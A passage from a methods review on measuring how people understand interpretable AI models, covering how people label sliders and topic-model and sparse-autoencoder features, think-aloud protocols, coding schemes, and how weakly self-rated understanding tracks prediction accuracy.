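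Labels can also be right for some pictures and wrong for others. For example, "3-5-6" may describe what happens to a 3 but be useless for an 8. Similarly, the direction that looked like "age" in one generated face also removed the glasses in another. People who work through the same few pictures are likely to overgeneralise in the same way.

The opposite problem occurs when participants understand a dimension but have no word for it. One student could "understand physically" what certain β-TCVAE sliders did but had trouble naming them because "there's not an agreed upon word for it". If the student left the box empty, this would count as a failure under the coverage measure. Researchers could instead ask participants to make a particular change, such as giving a 4 a wider top, and see whether they choose the right slider.

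A direct test of a label is whether other people can use it:

1. Choose a starting picture that the people who wrote the labels didn't see.
2. Make four altered versions, each by moving a different slider of the same model.
3. Show all five pictures to new participants, with the label for one of the sliders.
4. Ask which altered version the label describes.
5. Repeat this with other pictures, and include some trials without a label.

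Random guessing would be correct in 25 percent of trials. Suppose people choose correctly in 70 percent of trials when they see the label, and in 35 percent when they are told only to pick the version that "the slider" made. They may beat chance without the label because the correct version looks more striking than the others. In this example, the label improves their accuracy by 35 percentage points.

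This test favours labels that specify a direction. A reader can tell from "thicker", but not from "thickness", whether moving the slider to the right makes the line thicker or thinner. The test also penalises labels that are true but too general, such as "changes the shape".

A program can check some labels, for example by measuring line thickness in a few hundred digits before and after the slider is moved. But it will only measure what the researcher thought to measure, so it could confirm "thickness" without detecting that the slider also closes the loop of a 6.

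### Why people choose different labels

The labels don't show how people chose them. *Objectifying the Subjective* (Hingmire, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked people to explain the labels they gave to the output of topic models. A topic model finds groups of words that often occur together in a large collection of texts, and researchers typically name each group after looking at its most probable words.

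Each of the 36 participants saw five topics from one of three collections: research papers on language processing, speeches in the US Senate, or programmers' questions about software design. For each topic, they saw 25 words in order of probability. They rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with ten statements, including "This topic is easy to label", then wrote a short label and explained all their answers. Participants spent an average of 5.5 minutes on each topic.

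For one topic from the Senate speeches, 13 of 14 people wrote labels about student loans or financial aid, and the other wrote "Desirable vs. Undesirable". For another, which contained words such as "freedom", "religious", "war" and "cuba", seven people mentioned religious freedom, while others wrote "Spanish-American War", "American Greatness" and "Random". Of all 15 topics, the first also had the most reliable averaged ratings (0.96) and the second had the least reliable (0.45).

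The written explanations show that people started from different words. The person who chose the Spanish-American War started from "Cuban", "America", "war" and "freedom", and said the words about religion didn't fit. Another, who chose religious freedom, started from the first two words on the list and doubted that "cuba" belonged. Hingmire and colleagues conclude that people anchor on a few prominent words and then adjust their interpretation to the rest, often too little.

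People could label sliders in the same way. Someone who first moves a slider while looking at a 7 may see it lean and write "lean", then treat what happens to an 8 as an exception. Giving each participant different starting pictures makes it less likely that everyone uses the same anchor. Only one researcher analysed the 180 explanations behind the theory, though, and people may have made up their reasons after choosing a label. The theory is therefore more useful for deciding what to check for than for estimating how often it happens.

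Some participants' explanations show how people could share a mistake. Participants knew that the Senate speeches dated from 2015 to 2017, but two of them, taking part in spring 2024, cited the current war between Russia and Ukraine to explain their labels for a topic on foreign relations. Others following the same news might make the same mistake, and agreement alone wouldn't reveal it.

Labels can also differ in how specific they are. For a topic about the language model BERT and how to train it, participants' labels included "BERT", "language model" and "Natural Language Processing". These are compatible, since BERT is a language model and language models are part of natural language processing. A coder who merges the labels loses the difference in specificity, but coding them separately records a disagreement that the participants might not recognise.

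Hingmire and colleagues argue that a topic isn't less interpretable because people label it differently. They reason that a topic is interpretable to anyone who can think of a situation that connects its words, and that people with different backgrounds will think of different situations. This argument is convincing for topics, which researchers use to explore texts from a particular point of view. It applies less well to sliders, because a slider changes the picture in the same way whoever moves it. If one person labels a slider "width" and another labels it "rotation", at least one of them has missed something, and the prediction test can help identify who.

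### When the dimensions themselves are arbitrary

In *Extracting Features from Ratings*, Selke and Balke (2011) argued that asking people to name dimensions has severe flaws that careful study design can't fix. They worked on recommender systems that represent each film and each user as a list of numbers and predict a rating by multiplying corresponding numbers and adding the results. Other researchers had given the dimensions of such systems names like "Romantic" and "NOT Monty Python".

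Three of Selke and Balke's objections concern the people who name the dimensions. The models typically have between 10 and 100 dimensions, too many for anyone to take in. Given enough time, people can find a fitting label for almost any dimension, which Selke and Balke call hindsight bias. Labels people write in their own words also vary so much that a study needs either more participants or a fixed vocabulary.

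The fourth objection is that there may be nothing in particular to name. Suppose a film has the values 2 for action and 1 for romance, and a user's interest in them is 3 and 1. The prediction is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. Now replace the film's two values with their sum and difference, which are 3 and 1, and the user's with half the sum and half the difference, which are 2 and 1. The prediction is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1, which is again 7. The same works for every film and user:

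ratings = A × B = (A × M) × (M⁻¹ × B)

A holds the films' numbers, B holds the users' numbers, and M is any reversible mixing of the dimensions. The model predicts equally well whether its dimensions are "action" and "romance" or two mixtures of them. Training usually includes a penalty that should favour one solution, but Selke and Balke point out that with so much data, training often finds only one of many nearly equivalent solutions.

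Selke and Balke therefore recommend not showing people the dimensions at all. People should describe the films before they see anything from the model, preferably in an established vocabulary such as genres. A program can then test whether the model's numbers for a film predict its genre. Selke and Balke also convert each model to a standard set of dimensions, so that equivalent models look the same.

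This advice makes sense if the question is what information a model contains. But someone using a picture generator has to work with the sliders it has, and the researcher wants to know whether those sliders have effects people can name. With five sliders, the number of dimensions is no longer overwhelming, and testing people's labels on new pictures would expose many that they had only convinced themselves were right.

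The objection still limits what a researcher can conclude from a label. A plain autoencoder may distribute rotation and thickness over its sliders differently each time it is trained, so "slider 3 is rotation" may be true of one copy without being a fact about handwriting. If the researcher trains several copies and different people find a rotation slider in each, they are more likely to have named something in the data.

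### Sorting the dimensions of vision models

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) reduced the internal representations of 162 vision models to 50 dimensions each and calculated how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models. They then selected 1,059 representative dimensions for people to look at.

Participants saw each dimension as a grid of the 64 pictures with the highest values on it, with at most one picture per object category. They classified the dimension rather than writing a label for it, choosing whether the pictures shared an object or concept ("semantic"), looked alike ("visual"), did both, or had no clear property in common ("neither"). They also rated how hard the dimension was to label, from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult).

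The researchers divided the dimensions among 71 versions of the survey and assigned 8 people to each. One question in every version told participants which answers to give. Of the 570 participants, 432 got it right. The researchers excluded the rest, which left about six per version.

To measure reliability, Mahner and colleagues split the raters of a dimension into two halves and checked whether both reached the same majority. These figures are about the choice of category, not the difficulty ratings:

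| Category chosen by the majority | Median share of splits in which the halves agreed |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.77 |
| Visual | 0.49 |
| Semantic | 0.43 |
| Both | 0.35 |

As with the inactive sliders, people agreed most when there was nothing to name. The disagreements about "both" look less serious than the figure of 0.35 suggests. When the majority chose "both", the other raters usually chose "semantic" (44 percent) or "visual" (42 percent), so they probably noticed one property and overlooked or discounted the other. For "visual" dimensions, the most common alternative was "neither" (43 percent), so those raters disagreed with the majority about whether there was any pattern at all.

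Four fixed categories make agreement easy to calculate, but they capture less information than free labels do. Two people may both choose "semantic" for a grid when one is thinking of dogs and the other is thinking of pets. A low difficulty rating also doesn't necessarily mean that a grid has a clear pattern, because a grid with no pattern may be very easy to classify as "neither". In a slider study, a difficulty rating is probably most useful alongside a free label, where it can separate obvious names from forced ones.

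Mahner and colleagues also checked the categories without human judgement. They tested how well a dimension's values could be predicted from the meanings of the object names, and how well from simple image properties such as colour and contrast. They then compared dimensions that raters had called purely semantic with those called purely visual. In about 90 percent of pairs containing one of each, the advantage of name meanings over image properties was greater for the semantic dimension. This is good evidence that the categories were correct on average, but not that any particular label was correct.

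A majority of raters found no pattern in 78 percent of the dimensions that recurred least across models, compared with 4 percent of those that recurred most. This answers part of Selke and Balke's objection, because dimensions that many separately built models share are not just an accident of one training run, and people usually see a pattern in them. However, Mahner and colleagues used a method that allows no negative values, which leaves much less freedom to mix dimensions than a plain autoencoder does.

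### Labels written by machines

In the same study, three multimodal language models (Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna) described each grid of pictures. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra then scored the descriptions for semantic and visual content, and the researchers converted the scores into the same four categories people used.

The result matched the human majority for 52 percent of the dimensions. An individual rater agreed with the majority in 65 percent of trials on average, so the machines were somewhat less accurate than a typical person. They were better at detecting semantic patterns than visual ones. Their scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the share of people who saw a semantic pattern and 0.54 with the share who saw a visual one. Mahner and colleagues conclude that the descriptions are informative but can't simply replace human judgements.

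Hingmire and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, which was already old by then, to rate how closely the words of each topic were related, rather than to name the topics. In all five attempts, it gave the topic about freedom and Cuba the highest rating on a three-point scale, although people's interpretations of that topic ranged from religious freedom to the Spanish-American War. The words are related, but people can still interpret them differently.

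Machine-written labels are most tempting when the model being studied is a language model. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a language model's internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at any time. Each feature is supposed to correspond to a concept. There can be many thousands of features, far more than people could label in a study. To label a feature, a person or another language model reads passages where it is highly active, instead of moving a slider, and writes down what the passages have in common.

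Labels for these features can fail in the same ways as labels for sliders. If the passages that activate a feature most are all about court rulings, a person may label it "law" when it responds to any official decision, including a referee's. A language model that sees the same passages can make the same mistake, so agreement between the two doesn't show that the label is correct. Comparing machine labels with human labels measures only how similar they are, and when they differ, it doesn't show which is better.

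The prediction test can compare them fairly. Suppose a researcher collects 20 passages, of which ten activate the feature and ten don't, including some near misses such as a lawyer's holiday. One group of people gets the label "law" and another gets "official decisions", and neither group knows who or what wrote the label. These are the results for a typical person in each group:

| Label | Active passages selected | Inactive passages wrongly selected | Correct decisions |
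|---|---|---|---|
| "law" | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| "official decisions" | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 18 of 20 (90%) |

Both labels help people find the active passages, so a test without near misses would have shown little difference. The test should also include weakly active passages, because a label based only on the strongest examples may not fit them. Nobody can test thousands of features this way, so the researcher should draw a random sample. Choosing the features whose labels sound most convincing would make the machine-written labels look better than they are.

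## Recording and coding what people say as they work

A label records what a participant concluded about a slider, but not how she reached that conclusion. If she talks while she works, the researcher may hear her guess that the slider rotates the digit, find that this fails for an 8, and change her mind. Her comments can also show whether she solved a problem by understanding the sliders or by watching the score.

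Researchers study reasoning tests in a similar way. In *Tell Us What You Really Think*, participants thought aloud while answering questions that tempt people towards a wrong answer. Most correct answers involved reflection and most of the tempting wrong ones did not, but there were exceptions to both patterns, which researchers could not have found from the answers alone.

### Saying a thought and explaining it

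Ericsson and Simon set out the theory behind think-aloud studies in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They argued that people can report whatever they are paying attention to because it is in short-term memory. That memory holds only a few items, perhaps four, and new ones push out the old. It is therefore best for people to report a thought as they have it, without describing or justifying it for a listener.

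How much this disturbs the task depends on what people have to do to turn a thought into speech. Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels:

| Level | What the participant does | Example with sliders | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speaks words already in mind | "Slider 3, then slider 2" | None |
| 2 | Puts an image or movement into words | "It's leaning further over" | Slower work, otherwise much the same |
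| 3 | Selects, explains or justifies | "I chose slider 3 because the 7 was too upright" | Different thinking, and so different actions |

For level 2, they cite a 1973 experiment by Karpf in which people learned to tell pairs of letters apart by features such as size and colour. Those who thought aloud solved as many problems as those who worked silently, but took about 50 percent longer.

Explaining had a larger effect in a 1962 study by Gagné and Smith, in which participants solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. Those who had to give a reason for every move needed fewer moves, and later did much better on a harder version. In a follow-up by Wilder and Harvey, people who gave their reasons silently also needed fewer moves, so the benefit came from thinking of reasons, not from speaking.

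A researcher who keeps asking "Why did you move that one?" may teach people to look for meanings in the sliders. This would probably help people most with a model whose sliders do have meanings, and so exaggerate that model's advantage. It is safer for the researcher to remind people to keep talking than to ask for reasons.

Even a question that seems harmless can weaken the evidence. If the researcher asks, "Did you think slider 2 was rotation?", a participant can say yes without remembering what she thought. "What did you think slider 2 did?" is better, but she can still tell from it what the researcher is interested in. The most convincing evidence is a remark she makes without being asked, such as "2 is turning it."

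Slider tasks are mostly visual, so people have to find words for what they see. Ericsson and Simon expected such reports to have gaps whenever the task needed the person's attention. They also found that people under heavy cognitive load talk less or stop talking. If a participant goes silent while using an entangled model, they could therefore be thinking hard or have stopped thinking about the sliders.

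### Whether people know why they did something

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often can't report what caused their judgements and behaviour. They describe an experiment by Valins and Ray with people who were afraid of snakes. Participants saw pictures of snakes, and slides of the word "shock" that came with an electric shock. They heard what they believed was their own heartbeat speed up for the shock slides but not for the snakes. These participants later went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who thought the sounds were meaningless. Yet their answers about how frightened they were of snakes showed no change.

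People can also fail to notice that they have changed their minds. Bem and McConnell had people write essays against their own opinions. Those who felt they had chosen freely moved towards the essay's view, but reported that they had already held their new opinion a week earlier, before the experiment.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour using general ideas about what usually causes it. Such explanations are right when the real cause is also an obvious one. Suppose a participant in a slider study finds the second model easier, mainly because she has practised on the first. If the researcher asks why, she will probably mention the sliders, since they are a plausible reason.

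Ericsson and Simon replied that the questions in these experiments were a poor test of what people can report. Some questions contained enough background for people to guess an answer. Others came too long after the event, or asked for information that people had never had in mind, such as how they would have reacted to a different experiment. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves accepted that people know what they are attending to, what they plan to do and what intermediate results they have reached, which is the information a think-aloud study collects.

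There is good evidence that such reports match what people do. In a card-sorting experiment by Dulany and O'Connell, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. This shows that they followed their sorting rules, not that the rules were correct.

The reply is weaker on the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed. Ericsson and Simon could only speculate about what better questions would have found because, as they admit, those studies were not designed to test people's memory of their thoughts. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) is harsher, calling Nisbett and Wilson's review selective and incomplete and arguing that their own data could reflect participants' responses to what seemed to be expected of them.

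For a slider study, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. A participant who says "Slider 3 is making it bigger" gives good evidence of what she noticed. If she says "I found this model easier because the sliders were smoother," she is offering a theory about why she found it easier, and the researcher would have to vary the smoothness to test it.

### What talking does to performance and workload

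In 2011, Fox, Ericsson and Best tested Ericsson and Simon's theory in a meta-analysis that combined the results of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Each study compared people who talked while doing a task with people who did the same task silently. Thinking aloud had almost no average effect on performance (r = −0.03, where 0 means no effect), but describing or explaining one's thoughts improved it. Talking of any kind tended to make tasks take longer.

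Ericsson was testing his own theory here, but the clear effect of explaining suggests that the method could detect changes in performance. Talking may still affect particular tasks even though its average effect is near zero. Some experiments have found that it makes people worse at recognising faces and solving insight puzzles, and it might do the same for matching pictures of faces with sliders.

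Performance can also stay the same while the task becomes more tiring. *Scrutinising usability evaluation* (Hertzum, Hansen and Andersen, 2009) compared silent work with classic and relaxed thinking aloud. In the relaxed procedure, which many usability professionals use, the researcher also asks about feelings, expectations and ideas for improvement. According to the summary in *Usability Testing*, people using the relaxed procedure took longer, scrolled more, moved between web pages more often and experienced a higher mental workload.

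Ross and colleagues asked their pilot participants to describe their strategies as they worked. They encouraged the ten students in the digit study to describe their impressions continuously and to label the sliders. Both instructions go beyond the classic procedure, so the students' workload ratings probably include some of the effort of talking. Researchers should not compare these ratings with ratings from people who worked in silence.

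Comparing models within the same session seems safer, because the students talked while using all three. But talking may not add the same load each time. Suppose a participant working silently would rate mental demand at 40 for a clear model and 70 for an entangled one. Talking adds 20 points with the clear model, because she has a lot to say, and 5 with the entangled one, because she mostly falls silent:

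| | Clear model | Entangled model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| Talking | 60 | 75 | 15 |

Talking has halved the difference between the models. It could also increase the difference if people struggle to describe sliders that have no clear meaning.

The extra time matters when a session is timed. A person who needs 90 seconds per problem can finish six in ten minutes. If talking adds 50 percent, as in Karpf's experiment, she needs 135 seconds and finishes four, so she has less practice by the time she rates the model.

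*Thinking aloud in the presence of interruptions and time constraints* (2013) presents a choice between avoiding side effects and getting more information. If a study depends on workload ratings, it is probably best to have people solve most of the problems on each model silently, rate the workload, and then solve one or two aloud. The researcher will miss some first impressions this way, but a pilot study can collect them, since its purpose is to find out what confuses people, not to measure workload precisely.

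### From a recording to coded statements

Coding turns speech into categories that researchers can count. For a slider study, the steps could be:

1. Transcribe the recording and line it up with the record of slider movements. Participants often say "this one", and the transcript alone won't show which slider they mean. Ross and colleagues' program saved the slider values every tenth of a second during steady movement, which is more than enough.
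2. Split the transcript into statements that each make one claim. "Slider 1 turns it and slider 2 makes it bigger" contains two.
3. Write a codebook that defines each category and gives a typical example and a borderline one. A few pilot transcripts are the best source of borderline cases.
4. Have two people code the statements separately and blind to the model, as with labels. Hide any phrases that reveal the model, such as a remark about choosing the digit.
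5. Calculate a chance-corrected agreement coefficient before the coders discuss their decisions, because discussion will make them agree more.
6. Settle the disputes by discussion or with a third coder, and keep the original codes. If a rule changes, apply the new version to every statement.

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) describe a similar procedure in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*. In a preliminary study with eight people, two researchers independently coded interviews and recordings of participants' interactions, and revised the codebook together after each round. Their agreement was very high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91.

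The comments from Ross and colleagues' participants fall into three broad categories:

| Comment | What it is about | What a researcher can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| "dial 3 is changing the size" | The model | The known effect of the slider |
| "dials 1 and 2 are moving the object in the diagonal way" | The model | The known effect of both sliders |
| "watch one slider and look at the alignment number" | Strategy | The record of slider movements |
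| "worried" that their account of the dials "might not be accurate" | Feeling | Nothing outside the participant |

Only statements about the model can be checked against it. A remark such as "I've got it now" belongs with the feelings, even though it sounds like a statement about understanding, because it expresses the speaker's confidence and doesn't describe what the sliders do.

Coders need a written rule for borderline comments. The participant who worked with the variational autoencoder for curves found its "squiggliness" "quite hard", which could be a complaint about difficulty or a claim that no single slider controls the waves. If the codebook counts a statement as a claim about the model only when it names a slider and an effect, this comment goes under feelings. Coders also need a rule for comments like "The score went up", which is true but describes the display rather than the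 model.

To check a claim about a model, the coder has to know which model it is about, and knowing that would undo the blinding. The simplest solution is for the coder to sort all statements into categories first, without knowing the model. Someone else can then check the claims about the model, preferably by moving the slider and looking at the result.

Ross and colleagues could check their pilot participants' comments because they knew the true factors of the shapes and curves. For the shape variational autoencoder, they calculated how much information each dimension carried about each factor. The first three dimensions mainly controlled position and size, and the other two controlled shape and rotation. This fits the participant's comments about the diagonal sliders and the size slider, but supports them only as a group, because the researchers describe position and size as shared among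 three dimensions. If the size slider (dial 3) also moved the shape slightly to one side, the participant's comment about it would be incomplete.

The comments on the curves also matched what the model had learned. The participant quickly found a dial for slope and another for vertical position, but not one for the waves. The model had partly separated the straight line from the wave, but it had not separated the wave's properties from each other.

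### What the ten students said about the digits

In the digit study, Ross and colleagues counted how many of the ten students made certain kinds of comments:

| What the comments indicated | Students |
|---|---|
| The plain autoencoder was comprehensible | 0 |
| The β-TCVAE was more comprehensible than the plain autoencoder | 8 |
| The β-TCVAE was less comprehensible than the semi-supervised model | 9 |
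| The semi-supervised model was more comprehensible than the plain autoencoder | 10 |
| The semi-supervised model was the easiest to understand | 9 |
| The semi-supervised model's sliders were at least partly understandable | 8 |
| They understood the semi-supervised model completely | 0 |

The order of the models is the same as in the students' ratings and the online results. This order is also partly due to the buttons, because all ten students mentioned being able to choose the digit in the semi-supervised model. Eight of them found its sliders at least partly understandable, which is better evidence about the sliders.

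The two zeros are less certain than they look, because they show only that nobody made those comments. A student who found one of the plain autoencoder's sliders fairly clear but never said so would still count towards the first zero. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who considered a record of someone's speech "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". The low ratings of understanding do support the first zero. Nothing comparable supports the second, because the statement "I understood what many of the dimensions meant" doesn't measure complete understanding.

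A researcher can avoid this problem by asking everyone the same question at the end, such as "Was there any slider you couldn't explain?" Each student then gives an answer, so the researcher doesn't have to interpret silence.

Like the labels, the counts depend on the researchers' own reading, since Ross and colleagues mention neither a codebook nor agreement between coders. The counts also combine the students who had five sliders with those who had ten, and each count is imprecise because there were so few students.

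### Counting correct and incorrect statements

Kulesza and colleagues turned what people say about a model into a score for understanding. Ross and colleagues describe the method. Participants looked at visualizations of a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, and answered questions while talking through their thoughts. The researchers transcribed the interviews and judged every statement about the model:

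score = correct statements − incorrect statements

People described the model more accurately when the visualization showed the whole model and contained nothing false, even if this made the visualization much more complex. Ross and colleagues cite this finding as a reason for letting people move all the sliders together.

The comments of the pilot participant who worked with the shapes show how the score would work. For the purpose-built model, this person said that dial 1 changed the shape and dial 2 the size. They were less certain that dial 3 changed the rotation ("seems like"), dial 4 the horizontal position ("probably") and dial 5 the vertical position ("I guess"). All five statements are correct, so the score is 5. If the codebook gave half a point for each hedged statement, the score would be 3.5.

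With the variational autoencoder, the participant identified two diagonal dials and one for size, which would score 3 points if each dial counts separately or 2 if each comment does. With the plain autoencoder, the participant named no effects and would score 0. The researchers chose which comments to quote, so these scores illustrate the method and don't measure the participant's understanding.

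The example shows how much depends on the rules for splitting statements. Subtracting also hides large differences between people:

| Participant | Correct | Incorrect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 7 | 7 | 0 |

A is careful, and B says whatever comes to mind. C says nothing about the model, so nobody could act on C's comments. D is wrong half the time, and someone who acted on D's advice would make many mistakes. Researchers should therefore publish both counts alongside the score.

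Talkative people can also earn points by repeating themselves or by saying things that are too vague to be wrong. A better rule is to give each slider a single mark: 1 for a correct description, −1 for an incorrect one and 0 for none. With five sliders, the score then ranges from −5 to 5, however much a person talks.

If participants are thinking aloud, their score should depend on their last description of the slider. Someone who says "maybe it's rotation", tries it and changes her mind has learned something. Subtracting a point for the first guess would penalise her for thinking aloud.

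### Scoring the depth of an explanation

In their main study, Sabouri and colleagues used a score that counts details and not correct statements. Sixteen people used two AI agents that edit spreadsheets. The agent called Pista pauses at each step and explains what it did, while the other makes all its changes and then gives a summary. After each task, participants explained aloud what the agent had done and why. Coders counted the parts of each explanation that mentioned:

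- a step the agent took, or its outcome
- the mechanism behind a change
- a formula
- a mistake by the agent
- a particular column, cell or value

Explanations averaged 4.38 coded parts with Pista and 2.94 with the other agent (p = 0.015). Sabouri and colleagues interpret this as deeper understanding. People completed nearly the same share of the task with both agents, 53 and 50 percent respectively.

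The higher count shows that people had more to say, but a mistaken account of a formula could count as much as a correct one. Pista also showed people formulas and explanations as they worked, so some people may have repeated what they had read. With the other agent, people talked mainly about errors. Spotting an error may take more understanding than naming a column, but each counts as one part.

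Checking the explanations would have been fairly easy, because the spreadsheet contains the actual formulas. A researcher could count correct and incorrect details separately and see whether Pista's advantage remains. Asking about a formula the agent had not explained would also help, since participants could not answer by repeating the agent's words.

### Talking during the task or explaining afterwards

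Sabouri and colleagues call their request a think-aloud prompt, but by Ericsson and Simon's definition it asks for an explanation after the event. Both kinds of talk are useful for different purposes:

| | Talking during the task | Explaining afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Best evidence of | What people notice and try | What people have concluded |
| Effect on the task | Slower work, and perhaps more load | None, if people don't expect the question |
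| Main gap | Silence when the task is hard | Forgotten steps and abandoned guesses |
| Main source of error | Questions that make people explain themselves | Reasons people make up later |

After people explain the first model, they will expect to be asked to explain the second. As with written questions, it helps to have everyone explain the practice model first, so that they expect the question equally for every model.

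A researcher who wants to know what people were thinking should ask right after a short problem. "Tell me everything you remember thinking during that last problem" gets an answer closer to a memory than "How did you do these?" at the end of a session, which invites a general theory. If the person can't remember, it is better not to press. Ericsson and Simon describe a boy who had correctly predicted when he would win a game but said he didn't know how he could tell. When the experimenters pressed him, he gave a rule that was wrong.

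Recordings of slider movements can help people remember. Ross and colleagues' program stored enough to replay a session exactly, so participants could work silently, rate the workload and then talk through a replay of the last problem. They might describe what they see on the screen instead of what they remember. The researcher can pause the replay before each movement and ask participants what they were about to do, although some will still guess.

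A participant can say what slider 3 does without remembering what she was thinking or knowing what caused her behaviour, so Nisbett and Wilson's objection hardly applies. The researcher can also check her answer by moving the slider. If a study is mainly about understanding and has time for only one kind of talk, it is probably better to have participants briefly explain each slider after they complete the workload ratings.

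## Checking reported understanding against what people can do

Researchers can check ratings of understanding against performance by comparing people, to see whether those who say they understood a model do better when tested on it, or by comparing models, to see whether people do better with the ones they say they understood. Ratings can match performance in one comparison but not in the other.

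### Two hundred people and a simulated classifier

The experiment by Baer and colleagues, which varied how correct an explanation was, also compared people's reported understanding with how well they predicted the AI's decisions. Each participant saw a series of randomly fluctuating curves. Somewhere along each curve, the researchers had added a peak or a valley that took up 15 percent of its length. Curves with an added peak belonged to Class A, and those with an added valley belonged to Class B. The random part had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people couldn't easily pick out the added one.

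A coloured band showed where the AI had supposedly looked. With fully correct explanations, the band covered the added peak or valley. In the other three conditions, the researchers shifted the band so that it overlapped by only 85, 70 or 55 percent. Even a perfectly placed band didn't reveal the class, because it only marked the location of the peak or valley.

Participants made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI used, and rated five statements about the explanations, including one about whether they understood how the AI works.

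| Correctness of explanations | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 |

When the explanations were fully correct, some participants predicted very well, while others scored near 0.5, the score expected from guessing. When explanation correctness was 70 or 55 percent, no participant scored above 0.75.

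As explanations became less correct, the share of people who agreed that they understood how the AI works fell proportionally much less than their average accuracy above guessing. The share fell by a little over a third, from 59 percent with fully correct explanations to 40 percent at 70 percent correctness and 37 percent at 55 percent. Accuracy fell from 19 percentage points above guessing with the best explanations to 2.5 with the worst.

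At 70 percent correctness, 20 people said they understood but only four named the right rule, so at least 16 claimed an understanding that they didn't put into words correctly. Some of them may have formed a coherent theory about the wrong part of the curve, since a misplaced band partly covers a stretch that has nothing to do with the class. Forming such a theory probably feels much like understanding the AI.

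### Ratings that agree with each other

The five ratings correlated with one another at 0.65 to 0.83, but none correlated with accuracy at more than 0.24. No rating therefore accounted for more than about 6 percent (0.24 squared) of the variation in people's accuracy ranks. Five items that correlate this closely have a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.9, which many researchers would report as a sign of a good scale.

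People's ratings were more closely related to their accuracy when the explanations were fully correct, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.43. In the other three conditions, most correlations were close to zero. Baer and colleagues suggest that people's ratings may reflect their understanding only when the explanation is correct.

At the two lowest levels, there is a simpler reason. People who guess on all 20 questions will still get different scores by luck:

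standard deviation from guessing = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 0.11

The actual standard deviations were 0.131 and 0.125, so most of the differences between people in those conditions were due to chance, and no questionnaire could have tracked them. The 85 percent condition is stronger evidence against the ratings. Its standard deviation was 0.179 and some participants predicted very accurately, yet most of the ratings were almost unrelated to accuracy. However, Baer and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory. With 51 people in each condition, the difference between correlations of 0.35 and 0 could be due to chance.

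They also split the people with fully correct explanations into the 23 who got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right and the 28 who didn't. The correlations were 0.21 to 0.33 in the accurate group and −0.15 to 0.10 in the other. Splitting people by their scores leaves less variation within each group, which tends to lower correlations, so these figures are only a rough guide. But they suggest that a researcher couldn't use the ratings to tell which of the less accurate people had understood a little and which nothing.

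People's predictions didn't always match their descriptions of the rule either. Of the 23 accurate predictors, 12 named the right rule, 9 named a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern. Some of those who didn't name the right rule may have learned to associate a shape under the band with a class without realising that this was the rule, or may have struggled to describe it. Of the 14 people who named the right rule, 12 predicted accurately. At 85 percent correctness, only 8 of 17 did, perhaps partly because the coders could count a brief mention of "peaks" as correct.

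A slider model resembles the fully correct condition, because the sliders control the model itself and can't misrepresent it. If the result carries over, ratings and performance in a slider study might be weakly to moderately linked. But sliders differ from coloured bands in so many ways that this is only a guess.

### What other studies found

Several earlier studies had raised doubts about ratings. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (2019), Cheng and colleagues had 199 people use different interfaces that explained an algorithm for university admissions. People understood the algorithm better when they could experiment with it or see its inner workings. Their trust in its decisions did not depend on the interface or on how well they understood the algorithm.

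Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) measured how much various explanations helped people predict a model's behaviour. Participants also rated the explanations, but their ratings didn't predict which ones would help.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports two online experiments and a think-aloud study. These studies compared two common proxy measures, predicting an AI's decisions (forward simulation) and rating trust and preference, with how well people made real decisions with the AI's help. Neither measure predicted performance on the real decisions. So forward simulation, which Baer and colleagues used to test understanding, can also fail to show whether an explanation is useful in practice.

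Recent studies report broadly similar results. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites a comparison in which ratings of explainability correlated strongly with trust but only modestly with accuracy. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), people saw explanations of software agents that learn by trial and error, and tried to identify each agent's goal. Two kinds of explanation got similar ratings for ease and understanding, but people's accuracy with them differed by about 20 percent, whether they rated their understanding high or low.

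Results are more mixed for counterfactual explanations, which tell users what change would have altered the model's output, for example that a house with a smaller garden would have had a lower predicted price. A point counterfactual gives one value for each feature, and an interval counterfactual gives a range. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) observe in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* that people consistently rate point counterfactuals as useful and satisfying, but that only some studies found an improvement in performance. A 2021 study by Riveiro and Thill found favourable ratings but no improvement in performance.

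The choice of test also matters, as Röber and colleagues' results show, although they didn't collect ratings of understanding. They divided 236 people into four groups, which received either no explanation, feature importance scores, point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. In the first part, participants saw an AI's prediction of a house price and estimated the true price. Those with interval counterfactuals came significantly closer than those without explanations. In the second part, participants had to work out for themselves what the AI would predict, and the groups did not differ significantly.

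Röber and colleagues count both results as evidence about how well people understood the model. The second part seems the better test, because in the first part someone could do well by staying close to the AI's displayed prediction without knowing how the AI had arrived at it.

### Better comprehension and the same ratings

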